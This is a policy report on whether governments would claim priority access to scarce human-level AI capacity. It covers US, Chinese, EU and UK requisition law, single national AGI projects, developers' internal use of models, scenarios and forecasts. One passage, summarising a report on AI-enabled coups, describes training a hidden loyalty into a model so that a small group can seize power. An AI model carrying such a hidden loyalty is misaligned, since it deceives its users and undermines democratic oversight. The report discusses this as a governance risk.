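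Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, all else being equal, but argues that it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that the government could protect several companies or require them to meet its standards. If so, the risk of theft is a reason for government involvement but not for a monopoly. People with security clearances are better placed to judge whether officials could in practice secure four or five large companies to the same level, and Forethought acknowledges that its authors are not experts on this.

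Protecting a model also conflicts with using it widely. A project could keep the parameters in two or three guarded buildings, but then it could run only as many instances as the computers there could support.

A second argument is that companies racing one another will skimp on safety. A single project could use some of its lead to check that its AI does what people intend, while a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. Forethought replies that regulation could slow all the companies together. Competition can also help, since companies examine one another's models for flaws and some customers prefer safer ones.

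Aschenbrenner's last argument is about who should control a technology this powerful. He compares giving a chief executive sole control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk the nuclear arsenal, and notes that AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Courts, elections and constitutional limits have lasted much longer. Kuiken gave a simpler argument to Axios, saying he would rather the US government had AGI than the Chinese government, but this does not explain why an American company should not have it.

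### China's response

Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead over China and therefore more time to pause when its AI became dangerous. Forethought doubts that the lead would last, because China might centralize its own developers, try harder to steal the model or blockade Taiwan. An American government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

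In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would be more likely to sabotage a U.S. Manhattan Project for superintelligence than to accept it, because the project's success could leave China defenseless. China might start with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually attack data centers. They expected the United States to do the same to a Chinese project, and thought the mutual threat could deter both sides from trying to dominate. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

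Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models, but weak enough for rival governments to see what was going on and interfere. A national project that achieved the best possible security would undermine that balance, and China might then conclude that it had to attack while it still could.

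Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. They rate a US national project as having a high risk of war, loss of control of the AI and permanent bad government, but a low risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders. They rate private development with light regulation as having a high risk of loss of control and misuse, and a medium risk of war and permanent bad government. These ratings are judgments, but they suggest that a national project might make the technology harder for terrorists to get and easier for a government to abuse.

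### Competition and access

A state monopoly might also be worse at building AI. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and less innovation from a single project, and the best researchers could leave, as they could after a seizure. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may welcome the delay, but it would work against a project meant to win a race.

Forethought is more worried about people outside the project. Competing companies would go out of business if they stopped selling to the public, so they have a strong reason to sell good AI to as many people as possible. A single project would not have that incentive. A company loses money every hour its instances sit idle, whereas an agency can leave them idle for months or keep them in case a minister needs them. The government could let private companies adapt the project's models and sell access, but officials could withdraw that permission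 at any time.

This objection is weaker in the first months of a severe shortage. If only 2,000 instances existed, a private developer would also leave the public with almost none, because it would use some for its own research and sell the rest to the highest bidders. A government might give a few hundred to public hospitals that could not win an auction. A state project would do far more harm if it still kept most instances for itself once costs had fallen enough to run millions.

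### Control by a small group

Aschenbrenner fears that the head of an AI company could overthrow the government, and adds that the company's employees could not prevent it because AI would have replaced most of them. He trusts the state more, partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. But AI could weaken that safeguard by replacing soldiers and officials as well. A president with enough AI instances to plan operations, process intelligence and control drones would depend on far fewer people who might refuse.

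Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that other people then use. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that help it seize power, such as planning or hacking. According to Forethought's earlier analysis, a single project makes the last two easier because no rival has a comparable model and few outside experts could detect the hidden loyalty.

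A state-run AGI project would have no supplier that could refuse the government, as Anthropic did when it publicly refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. But a company's refusal is a weak check unless its rivals refuse too, and Anthropic's rivals mostly did not.

Private concentration has its own dangers. A company has no army or police and has to obey the law, but voters cannot remove its chief executive. Its competitors may not last if its AI becomes good enough at AI research to leave them far behind. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects a handful of giant companies to absorb much of the economy and then either take over governments or be taken over by them. The public-private consortium deserves particular suspicion because it could give the same few people a company's technical skill and a state's legal powers.

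Forethought thinks a centralized project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but says it is very uncertain. It also argues that centralization is not inevitable. Rising costs favor fewer projects, but two can survive if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, and the government can pursue its security interests through contracts. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

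This evidence favors having several developers under strict government security rules over a single project, at least while no company has a long lead. If one did, the choice would be harder because the government might face a private monopoly, which it could either regulate or take over. Regulating it would require officials who understood what the company's AI was doing.

Those officials would probably need AI of their own. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving several independent bodies access to advanced capabilities, which in a shortage means setting instances aside for them. If a national project could run 2,000 instances, reserving 100 for Congress, the courts and outside auditors would take up 5% of its capacity. This would help little if the officials under investigation could switch those instances off.

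## How states outside the US could claim capacity

A government can compel only the people and property within its reach, so a priority law is of little use to a country with no inference capacity to claim. The United States and China have both frontier developers and large numbers of chips. Most other states have, at best, some data centers that run a foreign company's model, and many can only buy access from abroad.

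Hosting a data center is less useful to a state than it looks. Kwiatkowski's *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* recounts that in 2023 Russia put the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management". A brewery can keep making beer after such a takeover, but a seized data center might not keep running the model, because the developer can hold the encryption keys in another country and the developer's home government can order it not to hand them over.

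### China

China's legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, for the first time since 2010, effective October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) describes mobilization under the law as converting "economic and social strength into national defense capabilities". The *People's Daily* (人民日报) published the text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). When China's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests are threatened, the legislature's standing committee decides on full or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and urgent, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission may act at once and report to the standing committee at the same time.

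The reference to "development interests" is new. According to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), it extends mobilization to overseas interests, the economy and technology supply chains. If so, a foreign embargo on AI chips could trigger the law without any fighting.

#### Requisition

The draft that the legislature published in April 2026 sets out the detailed rules on requisition. Governments at county level and above may requisition civilian resources once the state has ordered mobilization, if its reserves cannot meet the need in time. The armed forces state what they need, and the local government takes it, registers it and gives the holder a receipt. Household necessities and the essentials of care homes and similar institutions are exempt, but data centers are not. A company that refuses faces compulsion and possibly a fine.

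Chinese law defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that an organization "owns or uses". Because the definition includes resources an organization only uses, Chinese officials would avoid the difficulty that American officials face under the Selective Service Act when a developer rents its chips. Model parameters fit this definition no better than they fit the American laws.

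The draft also covers staff, which no American seizure law still in force does. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe "national defense service" during mobilization, with some exemptions. The age limits do not apply to people with special technical skills. The service includes support for military operations, so officials could probably order engineers to keep a requisitioned data center running.

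Under the draft, the government returns property after use and pays fair compensation for direct economic losses. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) contains the same standard. A developer could expect some compensation for worn-out chips but perhaps none for lost customers. It would also have trouble contesting the amount because, as Domino Theory notes, China's courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party. The legislature added expropriation to the title of the requisition chapter before adopting the law, which suggests that the state can now keep some of what it takes.

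#### Whether the law covers computing power

The April draft never mentions computing power. The closest provision on priority is Article 49 of the adopted law. It requires companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research, production and maintenance to serve those needs first during mobilization. The article would probably apply to a cloud company that runs a model for a drone manufacturer. An intelligence agency that wanted 5,000 instances for its own analysts would have a weaker claim because it is not making or repairing military products, but it could ask for a requisition instead.

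Datenna, which sells research on Chinese firms, says in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) that Article 8 explicitly brings AI into the law. Article 8 refers only to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields", which surely include AI but create no specific duty to provide it. Hoffman argues more carefully in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*. She points out that the draft extended existing duties on stockpiling and priority supply to data and software, and concludes that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilize.

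Chinese official texts mention computing power when the aim is to build more of it. The 15th Five-Year Plan has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, also promotes AI infrastructure, including computing power. Neither the chapter nor the amended law sets out who would be served first in a shortage.

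The mobilization law now gives companies an explicit legal duty to provide accurate data for surveys of what the state could mobilize, a law professor told China Military Online. This less prominent change may matter more for AI, because officials could use the surveys to learn which companies have AI chips and where. The United States planned to collect similar information under the 2023 executive order that Trump revoked.

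#### Influence without a mobilization order

The Chinese government could probably get a few thousand instances without using the law. State-owned telephone companies run many of the country's data centers, and since 2022 a national program has steered new ones toward eight regional hubs. Developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, and a 2017 law requires organizations to assist with intelligence work. In 2025 officials discouraged technology companies from buying certain Nvidia chips that the companies wanted. A developer that depends on the state for permission, electricity and often chips is unlikely to refuse a request for priority access.

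So the revised law adds most in a large emergency, when officials in many provinces have to act together and some companies would lose most of their business. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, similarly describes the revision as a considerable extension of the state's ability to mobilize technology quickly, though not a revolution. It finds no sign that Beijing is planning an offensive soon.

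China's difficulty is its limited number of chips. If it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, as the AI 2027 forecast projected, then even with full legal authority over all of it, the state would have far less than American companies do. Giving itself priority might therefore not secure enough capacity.

### The European Union

The EU has two laws that let it put some orders ahead of others in a crisis, and neither reaches inference.

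The Chips Act of 2023 contains the stronger power, which lets the European Commission issue priority-rated orders to certain chip factories in a crisis. The Council, which represents the member states, must first activate a crisis stage on a proposal from the Commission. It can do so when a serious shortage of semiconductors prevents critical sectors, such as health, energy or defense, from getting or repairing essential products. The factories covered are mainly those that have received special status under the Act or have accepted the possibility of such orders in return for public money. An order overrides the factory's other contracts and protects it from liability for breaking them. The buyer pays a fair and reasonable price.

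A factory can ask the Commission to review the order if it lacks the capability or capacity to fill the order, even when putting it first, or if the order would impose an unreasonable economic burden and particular hardship.

The Act covers chips, the materials needed to make them and intermediate products, but not computing time on chips already installed. Even for chips, it would do little for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. The large factory that Taiwan's TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden is meant for older types of chip used in cars and industry.

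The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers a much wider range of crises. The Council activates an emergency mode for up to six months at a time and lists the goods and services that matter in that crisis. The Council could list AI services, but the Commission can make priority-rated requests only for goods. The regulation also excludes semiconductors, which it leaves to the Chips Act. A company may decline a request. If it accepts, the request becomes binding and takes precedence over other contracts, and the Commission can fine the company for not delivering.

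For computing services, the more useful part of the regulation is joint purchasing, which lets the Commission buy listed services on behalf of several member states. This might get a better price, but it doesn't give Europe priority over other buyers.

Some national governments have stronger powers. Since 2023, French law has let the government requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to counter a current or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation. France has both data centers and an AI developer, Mistral. Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, so the government could be certain of getting capacity, but not of getting human-level AI.

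### The United Kingdom

British ministers can make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in part of the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare counts only in certain forms, including loss of life and disruption of health services, energy supplies or communications. A shortage of AI would not qualify by itself, but it might if hospitals had become unable to treat patients without a model.

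Once the conditions are met, regulations can requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation", and they can give a person or company a function to perform. Ministers could therefore take over a data center, or leave it with its owner and require the owner to give the health service priority.

The limits are mostly about necessity and time:

- The need must be urgent, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to meet it.
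- Each provision must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency.
- The regulations must respect human rights law, which normally means paying for property despite the words "with or without compensation".
- They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.
- They cannot ban strikes or impose military service.

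Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they asked Parliament for a new law instead. In a war they could also use the royal prerogative, the common-law power under which Britain requisitioned the *QE2*. Neither power would help much against a shortage that began abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company decides where its models run, and ministers cannot requisition data centers in the United States.

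### Public computing as insurance

A state without a frontier developer can buy its own chips and run an open-weight model on them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding a model's parameters does not depend on a vendor's policies or finances, and that no vendor can take the model away. This is true of parameters the government has already downloaded, but it still needs enough chips to run the model, and foreign governments can restrict access to those.

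The table applies the two hypothetical models from earlier sections to some public and partly public machines. For the planned sites, it uses the Commission's rough target of 100,000 chips each.

| Machine or program | AI chips | Instances at 8 chips each | Instances at 200 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol, running since 2025 | 5,448 | 681 | 27 |
| JUPITER, western Germany, running since 2025 | about 24,000 | 3,000 | 120 |
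| One planned EU AI gigafactory | about 100,000 | 12,500 | 500 |
| Seven planned gigafactories | about 700,000 | 87,500 | 3,500 |

The gigafactories, large computing centers for AI, were still a plan in late 2026. Xinhua reported in November that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, wanted seven for about €30 billion. Until they open, Europe's public machines could run many copies of a modest model but very few of a demanding one. If a government claimed these machines, their current users, mostly scientists, would have to stop work.

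Private investors are expected to pay for most of the gigafactories and will want to sell most of the capacity. If governments held a third of the computing time on all seven, they would have the equivalent of about 233,000 chips, enough to run 1,170 instances of the 200-chip model across 27 countries. They could get far more for their money by writing an emergency clause into each site's contract that lets them use the other two-thirds as well. Adding such a clause during a shortage would be much harder.

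The choice of model is also a weak point, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 rivals the leading American models, but Hoffman reports that a White House adviser accused the company of stealing capabilities from Anthropic and that the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Those reasons alone might make a European hospital hesitate to rely on Moonshot's models. The Chinese government could also stop developers from publishing their next models, although copies already in Europe would keep working.

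### When an American order displaces a European hospital

The example developer in the section on the Defense Production Act can run 2,000 instances and has sold 1,900. A French hospital network has reserved 20 of those to help doctors read scans and plan treatment. If the Pentagon places a rated order for 500, the developer can supply the 100 unsold instances but has to take the other 400 from its customers.

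If the developer cut every customer by the same proportion, the French hospital network would lose about four of its 20 instances. But the developer can choose who loses service. If European customers hold 400 instances in total, it could fill the whole order by cutting them off, and the French network would lose all 20. The developer has some reason to do this, because American hospitals can complain to their senators.

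#### What the hospitals could do

A claim for damages in an American court would probably fail, because section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a supplier that complies with an order. The hospitals would have a better chance in a French court. European customers often sign with a developer's Irish subsidiary, under a European country's law. EU rules let a French court give effect to a foreign mandatory rule if that rule makes performance unlawful in the country where the contract is to be performed. If the developer had promised to run the service from chips near Paris, an American order would not make running it there unlawful under French law.

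The contract is a bigger obstacle, because such contracts commonly excuse failures caused by government orders and cap damages at around a year's fees. The hospitals might get their money back and be free to leave, but they would have no obvious alternative provider.

A court can sometimes order delivery. In April 2021 the European Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels over late Covid-19 vaccines, arguing among other things that the company had served Britain first. Eight weeks later the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, and the two sides settled in September. The developer would have a stronger defense because it could cite a government order, while AstraZeneca could cite only another customer's contract. Eight weeks is also a long time for a hospital to go without the AI capacity it uses to read scans.

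#### What the French government could do

Diplomacy might be quicker. In the same month, the head of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked President Biden to release American raw materials for vaccines. US officials replied that they had not banned exports but that rated orders for American manufacturers came first. Nine days after the appeal, the White House promised India the materials it needed for one of the vaccines.

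France could ask American officials to give the hospitals' order its own rating instead of an exception. They could do so under the Defense Production Act because its definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. The order would then rank equally with the Pentagon's DO order, and the developer would have to take the 20 instances from its unrated customers. Several allied defense ministries, including Britain's and Italy's, already have arrangements with the Pentagon for requesting ratings on military purchases. Hospitals have no such arrangement, and France would need Washington's goodwill when other allies were asking for it too.

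EU law offers few ways to claim AI capacity. Under the Chips Act, if a foreign priority order to a European chip company harms critical sectors, the Commission can make the company put European orders first. No equivalent exists for AI services. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation that allows trade retaliation, applies when a foreign government uses economic pressure to change European policy. A US order that only serves American needs does not qualify, unless Washington offers to restore the service in return for a concession.

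A cheaper fallback is to move the hospitals' AI use to a public supercomputer such as JUPITER. With an open-weight model that needs 8 chips per instance, 20 instances would take 160 chips, less than 1% of JUPITER. The doctors would get a weaker model, and the hospitals would have to test it before trusting it with patients, so they should test it before they need the fallback.

France could also use its own requisition power over chips in France. If the developer runs some of its instances near Paris, the French government could order it to keep 20 there for the hospitals. The developer could obey both governments, because the Pentagon ordered 500 instances and probably does not care where they run. Some other customer, perhaps in a country with no data centers, would lose service instead.

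That works only while the claims are small. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 instances run in Europe and European governments claim all of them. The other 1,400 would cover an American order for 500, but not one for 1,500. Given the larger order, the developer would have to disobey either the US or the Europeans. It would probably obey the US, which can prosecute its executives and cut off its supply of chips.

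## Would states claim scarce human-level AI first?

The prediction that states would be first in line for human-level AI rests on five premises:

1. When human-level AI arrives, people want more of it than the available chips can run.
2. States have urgent uses for it that need a large share of the capacity.
3. Ordinary buying would not get them that share in time.
4. They have the legal or informal power to take it.
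5. Courts, developers, voters and allies would not stop them.

No one needs priority access to human-level AI if there is enough for everyone. A state that can buy the capacity it needs may still get it first, but only by outbidding other buyers.

### Whether capacity would be short

A shortage at the start looks likely, but it may last only months. By the rough estimate in the first section, a developer that could run 2,000 instances on the first day could run 5,000 about five months later. Faster AI research would shorten the wait. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, though Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. If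 efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the wait for 5,000 instances would fall to about three months.

A state has little need to requisition AI capacity if it can wait three months. But it can't wait during a cyberattack or an invasion, and officials who expect human-level AI to speed up weapons research may think the first three months matter most. The premise that states would claim capacity first therefore holds for emergencies that begin early, but is much weaker for ordinary government business.

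The government could also try to end the shortage sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed using Title I of the Defense Production Act to speed up production of data center components, which would add capacity instead of moving it from one user to another. That could help in a long shortage, but probably not in one lasting a few weeks.

### Developers as rival claimants

The state's main rivals for capacity may be the developers, who want it for their own research and have the model before anyone else does.

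*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, gives an idea of how much the company's researchers want AI agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, The Rundown AI reported. That was up from just over $600 in mid-August (Fortune, 2026), which fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Nobody had to make that trade, so the answer is only a rough sign of how much researchers value the agents.

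Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, or about 46 hours, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. At that rate, a thousand researchers would keep 1,900 instances busy. If the first human-level model needed 200 chips per instance, those researchers could use almost all of the hypothetical fleet of 2,000 instances before any public or private customer got one.

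Developers may also decide not to sell their best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources said Anthropic and OpenAI had struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to release. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

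If developers kept these models to themselves, the state would have no commercial customers to displace. It might be the only outsider with access and still have lower priority than the developer's researchers. Developers could also resist a rated order more easily, because of the exception for things a supplier makes only for its own use.

Officials would be tempted to take the chips a developer uses for research, because doing so would not cut off any hospital's access to AI. But the developer could reasonably reply that losing the chips would delay its next model and help China catch up. Officials who believe they are in a race with China may let the developer keep them.

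### Whether states could use a large share

A state can urgently need AI and still be unable to use much of it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames dysfunctional procurement and a shortage of classified computing power for delaying or ending AI projects in US agencies.

People also have to direct the instances and check their work. Running around the clock, 5,000 instances do the equivalent of 15,000 eight-hour workdays every day. If each official could supervise as much work as an OpenAI researcher does, the state would need about 2,600 officials. The Pentagon has some 3 million employees, but few of them have as much practice at this as those researchers, and even OpenAI's researchers complain about their agents' research judgment.

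Some work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, needs less supervision. Thousands of AI instances can search separate programs at the same time, and automated tests can catch many bad patches. Demand also has no fixed limit when an opponent is doing the same work. A military trying to find flaws before its enemy does can gain from every extra instance, whereas a ministry that translates documents needs a fixed amount of AI. A state could therefore plausibly claim a large share of inference capacity for cyber operations, and perhaps for intelligence and weapons design. Most other agencies would probably struggle to use that much in the first few months.

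### Whether money would be enough

For the United States, the weakest premise is that the government would fail to buy the capacity it needs. The country's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Running 5,000 instances of the 200-chip model for a year would cost about $26 billion, or 4% of that sum. Congress can approve that much quickly in a crisis, as it did when it passed $40 billion in emergency spending three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

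The government could also pay data center owners for priority access. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or just over 5% of its value. That estimate assumes ordinary prices, but a government that wanted a new data center's first year of capacity could offer several times as much.

A government can buy capacity only if someone is willing to sell it. Customers with reserved capacity may refuse to give it up, and a developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead of its rivals may refuse almost any price for its research chips. Even after agreeing on a price, the two sides could spend weeks arguing about terms of use. Smaller states also could not keep up with the bidding.

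### Whether states have the power

Most governments outside the United States and China have too few chips within reach for their legal powers to matter much. In the United States, a rated order for inference that a developer already sells would probably survive a legal challenge, but an order for a model the developer doesn't sell, or the seizure of a running service, would have a much weaker legal basis.

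Governments can fill some of these gaps with informal pressure, because developers want contracts, electricity and freedom to export. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* covered both the voluntary early-access order and the talk of government stakes in AI companies. Together, these developments might make a developer hesitate to refuse a government request.

But in the known cases, officials have used this kind of pressure only to delay or narrow releases, as in the dispute over Mythos. Handing over capacity would hurt a developer more than a delay, which loses it some weeks of sales. Losing a third of its fleet could drive away customers for good and set back its research. Pressure would probably get the government a few percent of a fleet, but officials would need a willing developer or a law to get a third.

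### Whether anyone would stop them

Developers can take the government to court and win, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. In March 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that prediction markets gave the Pentagon's supply chain designation a 28% chance of surviving. It also noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had at least $100 billion at stake in Anthropic and had good lobbyists. The outcome so far is mixed, since two courts have disagreed about the designation.

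Courts may be too slow to protect a developer's capacity. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures 27 days after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, which was quick for a court. In a two-week emergency, even a ruling that quick would come after the government had finished using the chips.

Bargaining may protect a developer better, because the government needs the developer's engineers to keep the service running and cannot force them to stay. Officials might well accept 300 instances today rather than fight to get 500 next month.

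There is little evidence about how voters would react. Claude rose from 120th place in the App Store in January to first on the weekend after Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon, but app downloads are weak evidence of how people would vote. People would probably accept AI rationing in a war, as they accepted petrol rationing, but resent it in peacetime. Allies have more influence over next year's chip supply than this month's, because new chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Dutch company ASML.

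### Three cases

These cases use the imaginary developer with 400,000 chips, which can run 50,000 instances of the 8-chip model or 2,000 of the 200-chip model.

#### A two-week cyber emergency

Suppose attackers begin exploiting unknown flaws in the software that runs power and water systems. The government wants to check 10,000 programs, and each check takes one instance 20 hours. That comes to 200,000 hours of work, or about 600 instances running for the full two weeks. They would take up just over 1% of the fleet if the model needs 8 chips per instance, and 30% if it needs 200.

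The government would most likely claim priority access, and the developer would probably agree within a day or so, because its own customers are under attack and it can pause research to free the chips. The government can also easily afford the bill, which would be about $120 million for the 200-chip model. If the developer refused, an emergency rated order could require an answer within hours. Officials might also ask the developer to cut off foreign users in case the attackers are among them. Requisition would make little sense, because the government could spend the whole two weeks learning to run the data center.

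The need might shrink before the two weeks were over, because utilities have to test each patch before installing it, and the model could soon be writing patches faster than utilities could install them.

#### A major war

A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips, so a shortage that would otherwise last months could last years. The military would want AI for intelligence, planning, cyber operations and weapons design all at once.

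Suppose the government asks for 5,000 instances of the 200-chip model, and three developers of equal size can run 6,000 between them. Meeting the request would leave 1,000 for everyone else, including the hospitals and arms factories that the war effort depends on. It would probably turn to allocation and divide all three fleets among military and civilian users.

During the Second World War, US military spending peaked at roughly 40% of national output. The same share of the fleets would be 2,400 instances, less than half of what the military asked for. The military's actual share could be higher, because people can give up AI more easily than food.

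Requisition becomes plausible if a developer defies an order, or if one developer has by far the best model and too few chips to run it. Courts would be reluctant to interfere during the fighting, but Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could take whole data centers.

#### Peacetime scientific research

A science agency that wants AI to search for new battery materials has a much weaker claim. It can usually wait six months, by which time the same ability will cost much less, and speeding up research in general does not obviously count as national defense. The agency would most likely buy or reserve capacity, perhaps 5% of the fleet, or 100 instances of the 200-chip model, for about $530 million a year.

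The government could also use the 100,000-chip machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory and a 10,000-chip companion, both described in CSET (2025). Together they could run 550 instances of the 200-chip model if the model's developer allowed it. Otherwise the scientists would have to bid against banks and software companies and would often lose, so the prediction that states come first would probably be wrong.

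### AI 2027 and other scenarios

The best-known story about a government consolidating AI computing power is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), which is based on trends, expert feedback and war games. It follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. In February 2027, someone in the government suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In August, officials draw up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for its Chinese rival.

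This plan would give the capacity to a developer, OpenBrain, because officials want its research to go faster. In the story, OpenBrain has plenty of copies of its model but too little computing power for experiments. By June 2027 it runs 250,000 copies on 6% of its computing power, so running 5,000 for the government would take about 0.1% of it. A state could therefore intervene heavily in who gets chips even if users faced no shortage of human-level AI.

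As written, the plan would also need a new law, since the Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953. Officials could carry out part of it without one by giving OpenBrain a rated contract, which would let OpenBrain place rated orders with any competitor that rents out computing power. A competitor that kept all its chips for its own use might be able to refuse.

A scenario like this can show how one decision might lead to another, but not how likely each decision is. We could have learned more from the war games if the authors had counted how often players chose to consolidate chips, but they wrote a single story. They also said their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and everything described here happens after that.

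Barnett and Scher compared four scenarios in 2025 without giving probabilities. They had seen no credible account of how light regulation could remain stable in the long run, and expected governments to step in as AI became more important to armies and economies. Their view supports the idea that states will want more control over AI, but it is little evidence of whether states will want a large share of the instances.

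### Forecasts

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the most careful forecast, which comes from a 2025 workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The forecast concerns the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. Assuming that someone in the United States builds this system by 2035, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. In a three-hour online session, they made their own estimates, read one another's reasons under pseudonyms, discussed them and revised their estimates.

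The average answer was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The 34% consists of a consortium of developers (14%), a single private contractor (9%), a government laboratory (4%), a company nationalized partway through (4%) and a company legally compelled to build the system (3%). Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government project if there were one.

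The organizers also showed participants what share of 35 earlier American innovations the government had led. The share ranged from 23% for past AI models to 78% for very expensive projects. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates after seeing this, but their final answers stayed close to their initial ones.

The workshop deliberately excluded cases in which a government acquires a system after a company has built it. Three participants thought this was the more likely course. The 66% chance of no government-led project therefore includes futures in which the government gets access ahead of other customers as soon as a private model is ready.

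Questions on public forecasting sites have mostly been about ownership and control. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) combines the estimates of 82 people. Manifold users bet play money, so they lose little when they are wrong.

| Date of forecast | Question | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Will the group that builds the first AGI be part of a nationalized organization? | 12% | Metaculus, 69 forecasters |
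| February 2025 | Will a government nationalize a top US AI developer by 2030? | 42% | Manifold |
| February 2025 | Will OpenAI be nationalized or subject to the Defense Production Act by mid-2030? | 31% | Manifold |
| September 2025 | Will the US nationalize a major AI developer before 2029? | 23% | Manifold, very few traders |
| November 2025 | Will any American AI company or project come under federal control by the end of 2028? | 20% | Metaculus, 82 forecasters |

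The forecasts differ partly because they were responses to different questions. A question about a government taking control of any AI company could include a small, obscure firm, while a question about the builder of the first AGI concerns a single organization. All five forecasts were made before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026. They suggest that forecasters took a government takeover seriously but mostly thought it less likely than not.

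Two later markets were about the Defense Production Act itself. In March 2026, Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) gave a 13% chance that the government would use the Act to compel Anthropic by July, which the government did not do. In April, Manifold's *Will the Defense Production Act be invoked in 2026?*, in which only about six people had traded, gave a 23% chance of any formal invocation during the year. In October, the president turned to the Act to boost fuel production.

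None of these forecasts covers whether the government will claim a large share of a developer's inference capacity ahead of other customers. A rated order for 500 instances would not change who owns the developer, and it would not count under most of the forecast questions.
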